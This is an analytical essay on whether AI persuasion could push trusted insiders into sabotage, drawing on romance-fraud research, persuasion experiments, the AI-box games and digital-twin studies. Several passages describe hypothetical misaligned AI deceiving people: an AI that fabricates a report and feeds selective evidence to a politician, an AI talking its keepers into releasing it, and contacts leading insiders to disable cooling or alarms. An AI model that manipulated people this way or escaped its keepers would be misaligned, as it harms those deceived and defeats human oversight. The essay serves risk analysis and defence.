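# Could stronger AI persuasion turn trust into sabotage?

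## What separates trust from sabotage

Sabotage means deliberately damaging equipment or disabling a safeguard such as an alarm or a cooling system. It is hardest to guard against when the saboteur is an insider, someone with authorised access to the site or system. Strangers on the internet get many thousands of people a year to trust them and send them money, but very few of those people go on to damage their workplace. The gap between trust and sabotage is the difference between how many people come to trust a remote contact and how many will commit a serious harmful act for that contact.

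People disagree about whether more persuasive AI would narrow the gap between trust and sabotage. Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does through communication, including lies. One view is that persuaders, no matter how skilled, can do little to move people against their own interests. Another is that a model with superhuman persuasion, able to move people clearly further than the best human persuaders can, might come to know one person well enough to get them to commit an extreme act. A third is that greater skill is not needed, because a model using ordinary manipulation on enough people would eventually find someone who agrees.

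### Why an AI system would need people

An AI system without a body depends on people for physical work, and nobody knows for how long. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI systems could run their own mines, factories and power plants with no human labour. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts his median at 50 years. They agree that well before AI systems can do without human labour, an AI could direct people wearing cameras and earpieces to do the physical work, though Lee does not think people would put up with it. Forethought, in *The Industrial Explosion*, also expects AI-directed human labour to come before fully autonomous robot factories.

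An AI system can pay people to run harmless errands, so persuasion becomes relevant only for acts that most people would refuse at any ordinary price. Semafor, in *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*, described RentAHuman, a startup that connects AI agents with people for hire. It lists more than 11,000 job ads, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was low and paid someone to bring more.

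Humans are deliberately kept in control of some of the equipment that an attacker would most want to reach. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, advised operators of power plants, waterworks and similar sites that large language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions, and that humans remain responsible for physical safety. All five nuclear powers that the Nonproliferation Treaty recognises have affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, though they have agreed on no definitions or means of enforcement. Rules like these protect against a machine's errors, but they also give an attacker who cannot get in through the software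 a reason to try persuading the person in control.

### How a remote contact works up to a serious request

Cultivation means building a relationship over days or months in order to ask for something later. Romance fraud, in which a fraudster poses as a lover or close friend, is a well-documented example. *Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025) combines 50 studies into a nine-scene script, from preparing a fake profile to defrauding the same victim again. Without the parts specific to romance and payment, the script consists of contact, trust, small requests and then a serious request.

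Some fraudsters look for wealth, or for signs of vulnerability such as a recent divorce, while others message huge numbers of people and see who answers. They then try to move the conversation to a private channel that the platform doesn't monitor. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficked workers, and learned that operators drop people at this stage who have little money, reply rarely or keep voicing doubts. Because of this filtering, the behaviour of people who end up trusting a fraudster is a poor guide to what a randomly chosen employee would do.

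Building trust takes the longest. Romance scammers "play the long game", according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026). Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan found that most of these frauds last several months, and that an extreme case ran for eight years. The fraudster sets up a daily routine of messages, discovers shared interests and talks about a future together. Much of this is tailoring, which means fitting a message to what the sender knows about one person. For example, the fraudster changes an invented life story as the victim reveals more. Many fraudsters also ask the victim to hide the relationship from friends and family, the people most likely to object.

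The fraudster next makes a small request, perhaps for help with a plane ticket, to test whether the victim will pay and to make a larger payment feel like less of a step (psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique). The fraudster usually presents the serious request as part of a crisis, such as a car accident or trouble with customs, that leaves no time to think. If the victim hesitates, the fraudster often goes back to affection for a while before trying again.

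The scam companies apparently treat winning trust and exploiting it as separate jobs. In a division of about 300 people that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% of the staff handled contact and trust. Once a victim trusted an operator, the operator had to pass the victim to a senior specialist for the large investments. The syndicates apparently consider exploiting trust too delicate for ordinary staff, even when they are asking only for money.

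### What romance-fraud victims do

People who come to trust a fraudster mostly pay money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 23,159 complaints of confidence and romance fraud in the United States' main register of internet crime, with losses of $929 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. These figures exclude long-running cryptocurrency investment scams, which also depend on winning victims' trust and which the FBI counts separately, at $7.2 billion.

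A smaller number of victims move money for the fraudster. They forward other people's payments through their own accounts, which makes them "money mules" and sometimes co-offenders. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan also found mention of victims whom fraudsters had drawn into drug smuggling. The closest look at how victims get this far is Christopher Huhn's thesis *Laundering Love*, which analysed more than 134,000 text messages between three offenders and 22 victims. Huhn found that three of the victims had laundered money knowingly, and that those three accounted for 87% of the messages. He explains this by repetition. The offender declares his love and insists the inheritance is real so often that the claims come to feel true. That may be right, but the message count doesn't prove it, since a victim who is helping to run a laundering scheme has a lot to write about. The sample also included only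 three offenders, so the rate of three in 22 can't be generalised to other victims.

None of the nine scenes in *Love as Bait* involves sabotage. Fraudsters want money, so they seldom ask victims to break anything, and few victims have had the chance to refuse. Victims who have committed a crime also have good reason not to report the fraud. The record therefore shows that trust is common and sabotage is rare, but not how many people would refuse to commit sabotage if asked. In Russia, where callers have started to ask, some fraud victims have set fires and planted bombs, according to *Scammers, Saps, and Saboteurs* (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

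There are still reasons to expect sabotage to be much harder to obtain than money. A person who wires their savings to a supposed fiancé mainly hurts themselves, and can think of the payment as generosity. An insider who damages a safeguard hurts other people, possibly their own coworkers. Doing so is also a crime, whereas giving away one's own money generally is not. Huhn's three launderers show that criminal liability alone does not stop everyone, though the victims of laundering are strangers the launderer never sees.

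Sabotage also can't be presented as reversible. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan report that fraudsters almost always promise to pay the money back, which lets the victim treat each transfer as a loan, but nobody can promise to undo a fire in a control room. Starting with small requests and building up also works less well for sabotage. A payment of $5,000 is a bigger version of a payment of $50, but no series of small favours leads gradually to wrecking a machine, and at some point the insider has to notice that this is a different kind of request.

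The workplace adds two more obstacles. The first is that colleagues are nearby. A contact who has persuaded someone to keep secrets at home cannot send the rest of the shift away, and some sensitive sites have two-person rules that forbid anyone to act alone. The second is that the insider has time to reconsider. Romance fraudsters rely on haste, and a bank transfer takes a minute, but an insider may have to wait days for the right shift and then walk to the equipment. This obstacle may be weaker than it looks, because a contact who can send messages all day will fill some of that time. Both obstacles depend more on the site than on the person. Someone who sets fire to an unguarded building at night faces neither, which is a reason to be cautious about using arson by outsiders to draw conclusions about sabotage by insiders.

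### Conversion, coercion and deception

A person can arrive at a harmful act by conversion, coercion or deception. The examples that follow are invented.

In conversion, the person comes to want to commit the sabotage. For example, a waterworks technician might talk to an online friend for months, become convinced that the plant is poisoning the town, and wreck a pump knowing what will happen.

In coercion, someone pressures a person into sabotage. For example, a guard sends intimate photographs to a contact, who then threatens to show them to the guard's family unless the guard keeps an alarm off for one night.

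A deceived person misunderstands what they are doing. For example, an engineer who believes that a contact works for the manufacturer might flip a switch for what she thinks is a routine test, when the switch actually turns off the cooling.

All three sites suffer, but only the technician has crossed the gap in the strict sense, by knowingly doing serious harm for the sake of someone trusted. The guard acts out of fear and may hate the contact by then. The engineer thought she was doing a small favour, which takes no more trust than any other small favour, and only the contact intended the damage. Coercion and deception can therefore produce sabotage without making anyone willing to do serious harm out of trust. A case in which a caller tricked someone into carrying a bomb is little evidence about whether conversation can make a person want to plant one. Defences also have to cover more than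 persuasion, since a workforce that nobody could convert would still need protection from blackmail and false instructions.

Real cases are harder to classify. Huhn found that some people knew they were committing a crime by moving money but still believed in the relationship. Because the three routes depend on what the person understands about the act rather than the relationship, this is close to conversion, and probably the closest example in the romance-fraud record. Huhn links it to earlier research by Clinton Free and Pamela Murphy on people who commit fraud together, which found that an emotional bond can make a crime seem justified even to someone not otherwise inclined to crime.

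Someone can also help a fraudster without trusting him. CBS News reported in *Romance scammers turn victims into "money mules"* that Laura Kowal lost her savings to a man calling himself Frank Borg, and by the second year was following his instructions on how to set up fake companies and bank accounts. Her daughter believes Kowal had realised it was a scam and became a money mule when she tried to get out. If so, her case is closer to coercion. A bank statement would look much the same either way, so a count of money mules cannot show how many of them trusted the fraudster.

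### How researchers measure persuasion

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides who hears the persuasion. In a study of 1,000 volunteers, for example, 500 might be randomly assigned to talk to a chatbot that argues for a new town library, while the other 500 talk to the same chatbot about cooking. This second group is the comparison group, which shows what people would have thought and done without the argument.

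Afterwards, 300 people in the library group (60%) say they support the plan, against 250 in the comparison group (50%). What participants say they think is an attitude outcome, and the effect on it is 10 percentage points. The researcher then offers everyone the chance to give $5 of their fee to the library campaign. Forty people in the library group do so (8%), against 30 in the comparison group (6%). Giving money is a behavioural outcome, and the effect is 2 percentage points.

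Without the comparison group, the chatbot would have seemed responsible for all 40 donors, but about 30 would have given anyway. A journalist could truthfully report that the chatbot raised donations by a third, although the increase was roughly ten people in 500. In groups of this size, that 2-point difference could easily be chance. The attitude result is much firmer, but changing an attitude doesn't require participants to give anything up.

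Many studies record attitudes on a rating scale, such as 0 to 100, and report how far the average moved. An 8-point rise could come from everyone shifting slightly or a few people shifting a great deal, so it does not show that 8% of people changed their minds. For extreme acts, the few who shift a great deal are the ones who matter. Some experiments measure both attitudes and actions. In a week-long simulated romance scam, Gressel and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted a chat partner and checked whether they installed a harmless app at the partner's request.

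The method can easily miss rare acts. If a conversation led one person in 10,000 to do something drastic, a group of 500 would contain no such person about 95% of the time, and the measured effect would be zero. Finding no cases among 500 people is also compatible with a true rate of about six in a thousand.

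## The case that persuasion against a person's interests has a low ceiling

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The prediction is part of a broader argument that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it.

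This prediction compares AI with human persuaders, who sometimes do talk people into such acts. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI might also talk the occasional person into something terrible, but about as rarely as a skilled human would.

### Why human skill might be near the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor think trained humans are already close to the limit in persuasion and in forecasting elections. Their reason is what they call "irreducible error", the error that remains however skilled someone is because the outcome is partly random. Nobody can predict the roll of a fair die correctly more than one time in six on average. Whether someone agrees to a request may likewise depend on how they slept or what a friend said at lunch. They contrast persuasion and election forecasting with chess, where human limitations turned out to matter a great deal.

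How much AI could add depends on how close trained humans already are to the ceiling. Suppose the best possible persuader could get 10 out of 1,000 employees to commit a harmful act. If trained humans can already get nine, AI could add at most one, but if they can get only two, AI could add up to eight. Nobody has measured how close humans are to the ceiling for sabotage, or for anything similar.

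In its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. It points out that someone who had only ever seen their native village could not have predicted a Steve Jobs or a Ronald Reagan. It also notes that the supposed limit in forecasting keeps rising. An observer in 1980 would have named professional pundits as the best possible forecasters, but researchers later found "superforecasters" who did better, and teams of superforecasters with good software did better still.

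The group's third argument is that there is no reason to expect humans to forecast perfectly, because they evolved on the savanna, where nothing selected for perfect forecasts. This argument is weaker for persuasion. A commenter on the blog post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* pointed out that persuading other people has long affected reproductive success, so evolution has probably optimised the human mind for it far more than for mathematics. Presumably evolution also optimised people to resist persuasion.

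So easy gains are probably rarer in persuasion than in mathematics. But people evolved to deal with persuaders they met face to face, not with an AI that is always available and can keep every message.

The comparison with dice also fits forecasting better than persuasion, because a forecaster can't influence the result, whereas a persuader who finds someone unreceptive can try again next week. Over months of cultivation, a persuader can overcome some of the randomness that defeats a single attempt by waiting for the right moment.

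### What would refute the prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor stress the words "against their own self-interest" because participants in many persuasion tests have nothing to lose. They cite *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. In some of its tests, researchers asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. In others, people gave up something small, such as a £20 bonus that went to charity, and people often give to charity unprompted. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such tests don't necessarily show whether AI could persuade anyone to do something dangerous.

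*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since reported experiments in which AI beat expert persuaders. The prediction now depends on whether that advantage extends to acts that would leave the person worse off. A fair test would randomly assign participants to an AI or a trained human, give both persuaders the same information and goal, and have them ask for something the participants really don't want to do. If the AI succeeded clearly more often, the prediction would be wrong.

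Narayanan and Kapoor set no threshold for how much more often an AI would have to succeed than a human to refute their claim. They also say they are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. Patience may be most of what it takes to cultivate someone. If an AI did better than a human fraudster only because it could reply at any hour for a year, they might not count that as a refutation, but the result for the victim's employer would be the same.

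The prediction is still largely untested, though *AI is not normal technology* (2026) argues that events are already falsifying it. The paper cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. It also cites several suicides that followed conversations with chatbots, and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after talking to one. The debates are weak evidence, since people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. The deaths are much more relevant, but a link between a chatbot and a death doesn't establish that the chatbot caused it, and there was no trained human for comparison.

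In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor returned to their general outlook in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Bommasani, which announced a new research organisation. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the effects. None of the four theses that sum up this worldview concerns persuasion, so the 2025 wording is still the one to test.

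### Interests can change

The prediction also depends on what counts as a person's interest. The invented waterworks technician who wrecked a pump believed that he was saving the town from poison and that this was worth the sacrifice. If a person's interest is whatever they want at the moment they act, then a converted person never acts against it, and no experiment could refute the prediction. A more useful definition is what the person would have wanted before the contact began.

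People usually cite cults as evidence that wants can change this much. Another commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argued that cult leaders such as Charles Manson try to change their members' values, not just offer them a way to get what they already want. The sceptic can reply that Manson, as the same commenter notes, used drugs and power games as well as words. A remote contact can't hand out drugs or control where someone sleeps, so a cult leader's success in person is an uncertain guide to what messages could do.

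An AI may also deceive people into sabotage, and a low ceiling on persuading them against their interests would do little to prevent that. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that trusting a capable AI will usually be in a person's interest, and that the main question will be whether they notice when some of what it tells them is wrong. An engineer whose AI assistant has given good advice 500 times has a sensible reason to follow it the next time. If that advice disables a cooling system, she has harmed her employer without ever weighing her interests against the harm.

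### Ten words, or ten thousand messages

The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted by another sceptic, says he is confident that the most incredible intelligence in the universe could not construct ten words that would make him kill himself, because "words don't work that way."

Caplan is very probably right about the ten words, but he is talking about one short message to one person, who is apparently in good spirits and has already decided to resist. A persuader with months to work and a choice of targets faces an easier problem. Caplan's wider doubts about AI are also less about the power of words than about how fast AI will improve. In *So Far*, replying to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he agreed that an unfriendly AI would want to persuade its programmers that it was friendly, but he disputed that AI would become vastly more capable in a short time.

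There are many degrees of persuasive power between ten words that fail to persuade and a machine that can make anyone do anything. The sceptic who quotes Caplan has divided this range into levels.

| Level | What the persuader could do | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Persuade people of some things, but less well than a friend or a good salesman | People know it is a machine and can close the laptop |
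| 2. Ordinary human | Match the best car salesman at a local dealership | A machine has little to offer in return, such as money or status |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Give someone entirely new goals, even a cause to devote their life to | Famous leaders may owe more to their circumstances than to their skill |
| 4a. Charismatic leader to many people at once | Do this across a large population, choosing what each person finds most persuasive | People may not differ enough for individual messages to help much |
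| 4b. Truly hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible | Hypnotists seem to need willing subjects |
| 5. Arbitrary control | Make someone do anything their body is capable of | The brain may be too chaotic to steer with words or sounds |

The ladder's author thinks that AI has already reached level 1 and would be surprised if anything above level 4a were possible. This view is sceptical of mind control, but even someone who rejects levels 4b and 5 entirely can worry about sabotage by insiders, because a persuader at level 3 could turn the waterworks technician into a saboteur if he were the right sort of person.

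The same sceptic's main argument for a limit is that intelligence can't make up for a narrow channel. A chess program far better than any human will lose to a mediocre player if it has only half its pieces. Similarly, a superhuman persuader that can send only 500 words might fail to talk an ordinary person into murder, however well it chooses them.

Text can limit both what a persuader learns about a person and what it can do to persuade them. Finding words that work on a particular person requires information about them, and much of what matters may never appear in what they type. The sceptic compares this to two computers that show the same picture but run different operating systems. An attack that works on one will generally fail on the other, and the screen doesn't show which is which. A system that can only talk also can't put a hand on someone's shoulder or give them a ride in a nice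 car, which puts it at a disadvantage if people are mostly persuaded by what others can do for them.

Romance fraud is a good test of this argument because the fraudster, like an AI, is limited mainly to remote messages. That still allows a lot of contact. The three knowing launderers in Huhn's study averaged tens of thousands of messages each. Fraudsters also manage with little to give, offering attention every day and promising the rest for later. An AI could do both, and an AI with a budget could also pay people.

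So the limited-channel argument is convincing for short conversations but much weaker for cultivation. It also suggests keeping the channel narrow as a defence. An employer can't stop staff from chatting at home, but it can make sure no outside contact is their only source of information about what a piece of equipment does.

### How people guard against being misled

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much harder to fool than most of us assume. He reasons that if listeners routinely lost out by believing what they heard, evolution would have favoured those who stopped listening, and communication would have collapsed. He therefore expects people to have evolved defences, which he calls "open vigilance". In his account, people compare a claim with what they already believe, consider whether an argument holds up, and judge whether the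 speaker is competent and means well.

Mercier thinks that when these defences fail, people mostly become more stubborn, not more gullible. By default, people reject surprising claims unless they have a good reason to accept them. He reviews research on propaganda, advertising and election campaigns, and concludes that they change few minds unless they fit what the audience already thinks.

Mercier also argues that people often hold false beliefs without acting on them. In 2016 a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding a child-abuse ring. Anyone who took this literally had reason to do something drastic, but most believers did nothing, and some only left the restaurant a bad review. One man took a rifle there and fired it inside. The case supports Mercier's claim about most people, but it also shows why the claim isn't enough for security, because the few who do act can cause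 harm.

Another weakness of vigilance is that it relies on signs of competence and goodwill, which a patient persuader can supply, as romance fraudsters do. An AI that has been useful for a year wouldn't need to fake its competence. On Mercier's account, people would reasonably trust it until it asked for something implausible. Their defences should then start working again, unless the request looked routine.

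Hypnosis is less of an exception to this than early experiments suggested. Those experiments seemed to show that hypnotists could make people do dangerous things, and in 1965 the psychologists Martin Orne and Frederick Evans tested the claim with a proper comparison group. They asked participants to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of strong acid with their bare hands, and throw acid at an assistant, with hidden precautions to keep everyone safe. Five of the six deeply hypnotised participants complied, as did all six people in another group who were only pretending to be hypnotised.

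Ordinary compliance seems to explain what looked like a special technique for overriding someone's will, which supports the sceptic by leaving less reason to believe in level 4b. The result isn't conclusive, partly because the groups were tiny. Everyone in the unhypnotised group also complied, so hypnosis could not have produced a higher rate. An experiment in which most unhypnotised people refused would have been a better test of whether hypnosis increases compliance.

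The result is less comforting in another respect, because ordinary people did things that looked dangerous to themselves and to someone else when a researcher asked them to. They later explained that they had trusted the researchers not to let anyone get hurt, so they had probably concluded that the harm wasn't real rather than agreed to cause it. An insider who trusts that a backup system will take over, or that a contact has cleared a test with management, might reason the same way. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people will knowingly commit sabotage, but fairly strong evidence that a trusted setting can make an alarming request seem safe.

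### Charismatic leaders and the luck of the moment

Charismatic leaders are the main evidence that human persuasion can go beyond these defences. Sceptics reply that such leaders succeeded mostly because their circumstances suited them. On this view, Hitler found a public already looking for someone like him. Rasputin's influence over the Russian imperial couple depended on their belief that he could heal their son, and opponents of that influence murdered him. A general skill at persuasion should allow politicians to rise to power repeatedly in very different circumstances, but few have done so.

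Sceptics also argue that, past a fairly low level of skill, a salesperson's success depends mainly on finding the right customers and making many attempts. If they are right, persuasion is more like noughts and crosses than chess, because extra skill soon stops making much difference.

Believers in superhuman persuasion draw a different conclusion from the same history. Most people may be susceptible to some leader, salesperson or friend, even if no single leader can win over most people. A system that could play whichever part suited the listener would be more persuasive than any one human, even if some human could do each thing it did. This is a reasonable argument for a ceiling above the best individual persuader. But it assumes that the system can tell which part to play, and that people respond to the part rather than to their history with the person. Someone might follow a brother into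 a crime but would not follow a stranger who talked exactly like him.

Circumstances also limit a persuader less if it can wait for favorable ones. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* notes that Lenin spent years failing until a war gave him an opportunity, and that an AI could wait too, or back several people and concentrate on those who made progress. For an insider, the equivalent of a war might be a divorce or a grievance against the boss, which are much more common than wars.

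### Whether people would adapt

The blogger wrote that post after arguing with a friend who thinks society resists new tricks. Flawed software stays vulnerable until someone fixes it, but people notice when strange things start to happen, and they push back. A form of manipulation that works well at first should therefore weaken as people learn about it. In one experiment with an online quiz, persuasion by language models did weaken over repeated interactions, while persuasion by humans did not.

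The blogger answers by pointing to twentieth-century dictators, who gained enormous power even though other people were free to adapt to them. But they also had parties and police forces, so their success is weak evidence of what conversation alone can do. Religion, the blogger's other example, partly supports the friend. The blogger concedes that adults are hard to convert because they already have competing beliefs, and that religions have grown mostly through high birth rates, conquest or official adoption.

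The blogger cites "AI psychosis", a popular name for cases in which heavy chatbot users develop delusions, as evidence that some adults are nevertheless easy to sway. The blogger says that some of these people have wrecked their lives on a chatbot's behalf and expects more ordinary people to become susceptible as models improve. A commenter on *My brush with superhuman persuasion* disagrees, saying that such cases are relatively rare and that causing psychosis is a different problem from persuading someone. The commenter seems right about controlled persuasion, because someone who has lost touch with reality may do something extreme, but not necessarily what the persuader wanted, when and where the persuader wanted it.

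How well people adapt to manipulation depends on whether anyone finds out about the attempt. Advertising and propaganda are public, so people can compare notes and become cynical. Cultivation happens in private, and its victims are often too ashamed to report it. Romance fraud is old, and police and consumer agencies constantly warn about it, but people still fall for it. Losses might have been higher if fewer people knew about it.

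Institutions can adapt more reliably than individuals. Once a site learns of one attempt, it can require two people for every dangerous operation, even if its staff are no harder to persuade than before. But the site has to learn of the attempt first. If an insider refuses a strange request without telling a supervisor, the contact is free to try a colleague.

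## The case that a model could know one person well enough

A persuader that tries one colleague after another has to find someone suggestible. A more alarming view is that a sufficiently capable AI could study one particular person, such as the only technician on a waterworks' night shift, well enough to get them to do something they would normally refuse.

The argument depends on the AI completing five steps. The AI gathers data on the person, builds a model that predicts their responses, and tests different approaches on the model, where a failed attempt can't lead to a police report. It then plans a series of conversations lasting months, and corrects the plan whenever the person reacts differently than the model predicted. If each step had an independent 80% chance of success, all five would succeed only about a third of the time. But the steps aren't independent, because good feedback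 at the end could make up for a poor prediction at the start.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he listed social manipulation among six "superpowers" that an advanced AI might have. An AI with this superpower could recruit human supporters, talk its keepers into releasing it, or persuade governments to adopt a policy. Bostrom was describing what a system could do if it had the skill, and sceptics dispute how much of that skill is possible.

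### The AI-box games

The best-known attempt to show that talk alone might be enough is a role-playing game. In the early 2000s some people proposed keeping an advanced AI on a sealed computer that could communicate with the people in charge only by text. Yudkowsky thought it would talk its way out. He invited people who were sure it couldn't to test this in a private chat, where he would play the AI and they would play a gatekeeper with the power to release it. He played twice in 2002, with $10 and then $20 at stake, and both gatekeepers let him out.

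The gatekeeper has to talk for at least two hours but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released doesn't count, because the gatekeeper has to knowingly decide to let it go.

Yudkowsky played three more games after people offered him thousands of dollars. The encyclopedia article *AI-box experiment* quotes him as saying he won the first and lost the other two. Other players have had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported winning once as the AI and once as the gatekeeper. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a gatekeeper's defeat. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

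Nobody can check how the wins came about, because the rules forbid both players to reveal anything but the outcome. Yudkowsky wanted this secrecy because he thought people who read the winning argument would insist it would never have worked on them. He may be right, but the secrecy also means nobody can tell whether the argument would have helped a real AI. One popular guess is that the AI player said a reported escape would make the public take the danger more seriously, which is a decent reason to lose the game but not to release a real AI.

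The setting also favours the AI player. A commenter on the frustrated player's post would tell a real AI that its case sounded plausible, then sleep on it and ask other smart people, but the rules don't allow gatekeepers to wait or consult others. The gatekeepers also knew they were playing a game. They stood to lose some pride and some money, possibly thousands of dollars in the later games, but they had even less reason to fear real injury than the participants in Orne and Evans's acid experiment.

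Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". At most, they show that some people who are sure they would refuse to release an AI will agree to do it when there is no real AI to release. Outsiders don't know what the players typed, so they can't tell whether knowing the particular gatekeeper helped.

### The analogy with adversarial examples

People who expect something closer to mind control sometimes point to machine vision. In 2014 the researchers Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy took a photograph that an image classifier had correctly labelled a panda and added a pattern too faint for a person to notice. The classifier then labelled it a gibbon, with 99% confidence. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. The brain is also a network that learned from experience, so perhaps it too has inputs that trigger absurd responses, and a long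 enough search would find them.

The panda attack worked because the researchers had full access to the classifier. They could calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the answer, and change every pixel in the most damaging direction. Nobody can do that calculation for a brain. But an attacker who can't see inside a classifier can train a substitute that imitates it, attack the substitute, and try the result on the original. This often works, because networks that learned from similar data tend to make similar mistakes. A simulated person would be a substitute for the real one, so the analogy depends on how accurate the simulation is.

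Such attacks carry over to people a little. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues reported in 2018 that images altered to fool several classifiers also shifted the answers of people who saw each image for less than a tenth of a second. But an insider usually has days to think, so a decision to commit sabotage has to survive second thoughts. An attacker can also test a classifier thousands of times from the same starting state, which is impossible with a person because every message changes the reader. The analogy makes it plausible that people have hidden weaknesses, but it gives little reason to think that text could exploit them to produce a specific act chosen by the attacker.

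### An adviser that people have good reason to trust

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* makes an argument that doesn't depend on the person having hidden weaknesses. In its main example, a busy politician once dismissed an AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state then had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, so the politician learned to listen to the AI. Later the AI falsely claims that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining the politician. A think-tank report and a flood of emails from constituents seem to support this, but the AI fabricated the report and amplified the emails. When the politician asks for opposing evidence, the AI supplies the weakest it can find.

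The AI in this story can influence the politician without much insight into the politician's psychology, because it has a record of good advice and controls what the politician reads. According to the post, it may rarely have to lie outright, since it can stress some evidence and leave out the rest. A politician who distrusts the AI enough to check everything will work more slowly than rivals who don't.

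The post predicts that such an AI would persuade most people of something "slightly crazy", such as the adviser's treachery, but not that 1 + 1 = 3. This prediction assumes that the AI is trying hard to deceive, that other AIs don't expose it, and that nobody has taken precautions. The post proposes precautions such as giving rival AIs a chance to catch each other's lies and not letting all the copies of one AI across a government share a large memory.

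*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) gives the argument some support. The researchers asked 407 people whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued against the experts. With each of the four versions of the assistant, most people who had first approved the budget then rejected it. This was an easy test for the AI, because the city was fictional and the assistant had the last word. But it shows that people may side with an AI against experts after one short conversation, even if the AI has no long record of giving them good advice.

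The trusted-adviser argument is strongest for people who see the world mainly through documents. A politician can't easily observe what an adviser is doing, but a technician can read a gauge or ask the person at the next desk. The argument also describes deception rather than conversion, since the politician never agrees to do harm. To get someone to knowingly do harm, the AI would still need the rest of the chain.

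### How well models predict individuals

Researchers test the first two links by building "digital twins". They give a language model a lot of information about a real person, tell it to answer as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's own.

The study that made the method famous is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke to each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours, about everything from their childhoods to their views on current issues. The participants also answered a long social survey and played economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Two weeks later they did the survey and games again, because people don't always agree with themselves. The early version made news with survey scores around 85% as high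 as the participants' own consistency. The current version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, has these results:

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly | Average error in the economic games (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| The typical answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic facts such as age, gender and race | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
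| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

On the survey, the richest simulation closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the typical answer and matching the person's own consistency. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. An AI that had chatted with someone for a few weeks might therefore know enough to predict many of their opinions.

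The economic games are closer to what a persuader would need to predict, because the choices cost the participants something. The two-hour life-story interviews did not help predict those choices. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports the same weakness in the earlier version, whose simulations scored 0.86 on the survey but only 0.66 on the games, on a scale where 1 means matching the person's own consistency.

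Digital twins have done worse on questions unlike those researchers used to build them. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people who had already answered more than 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies, and put the same questions to each person's twin. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article. The twins' accuracy was 0.748 out of 1. Twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and a model with no information about the person scored 0.734.

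The extra data did help a little with ranking people. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was about 0.20, compared with 0.15 using demographics alone, on a scale where 0 means no agreement about who scores higher than whom and 1 means perfect agreement. Even a weak ranking has some value to someone choosing among thousands of possible targets, but it is much less useful for predicting what one particular technician will do.

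Newer work has improved on this without closing the gap. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), using only the relevant parts of someone's past answers, rather than all of them, raised exact accuracy from about 57% to 62%. Park and colleagues found that their richest simulations matched the real person more closely than they matched a generic simulation, the reverse of Peng's result. But *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that standard twins with more than 500 answers per person reproduce only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

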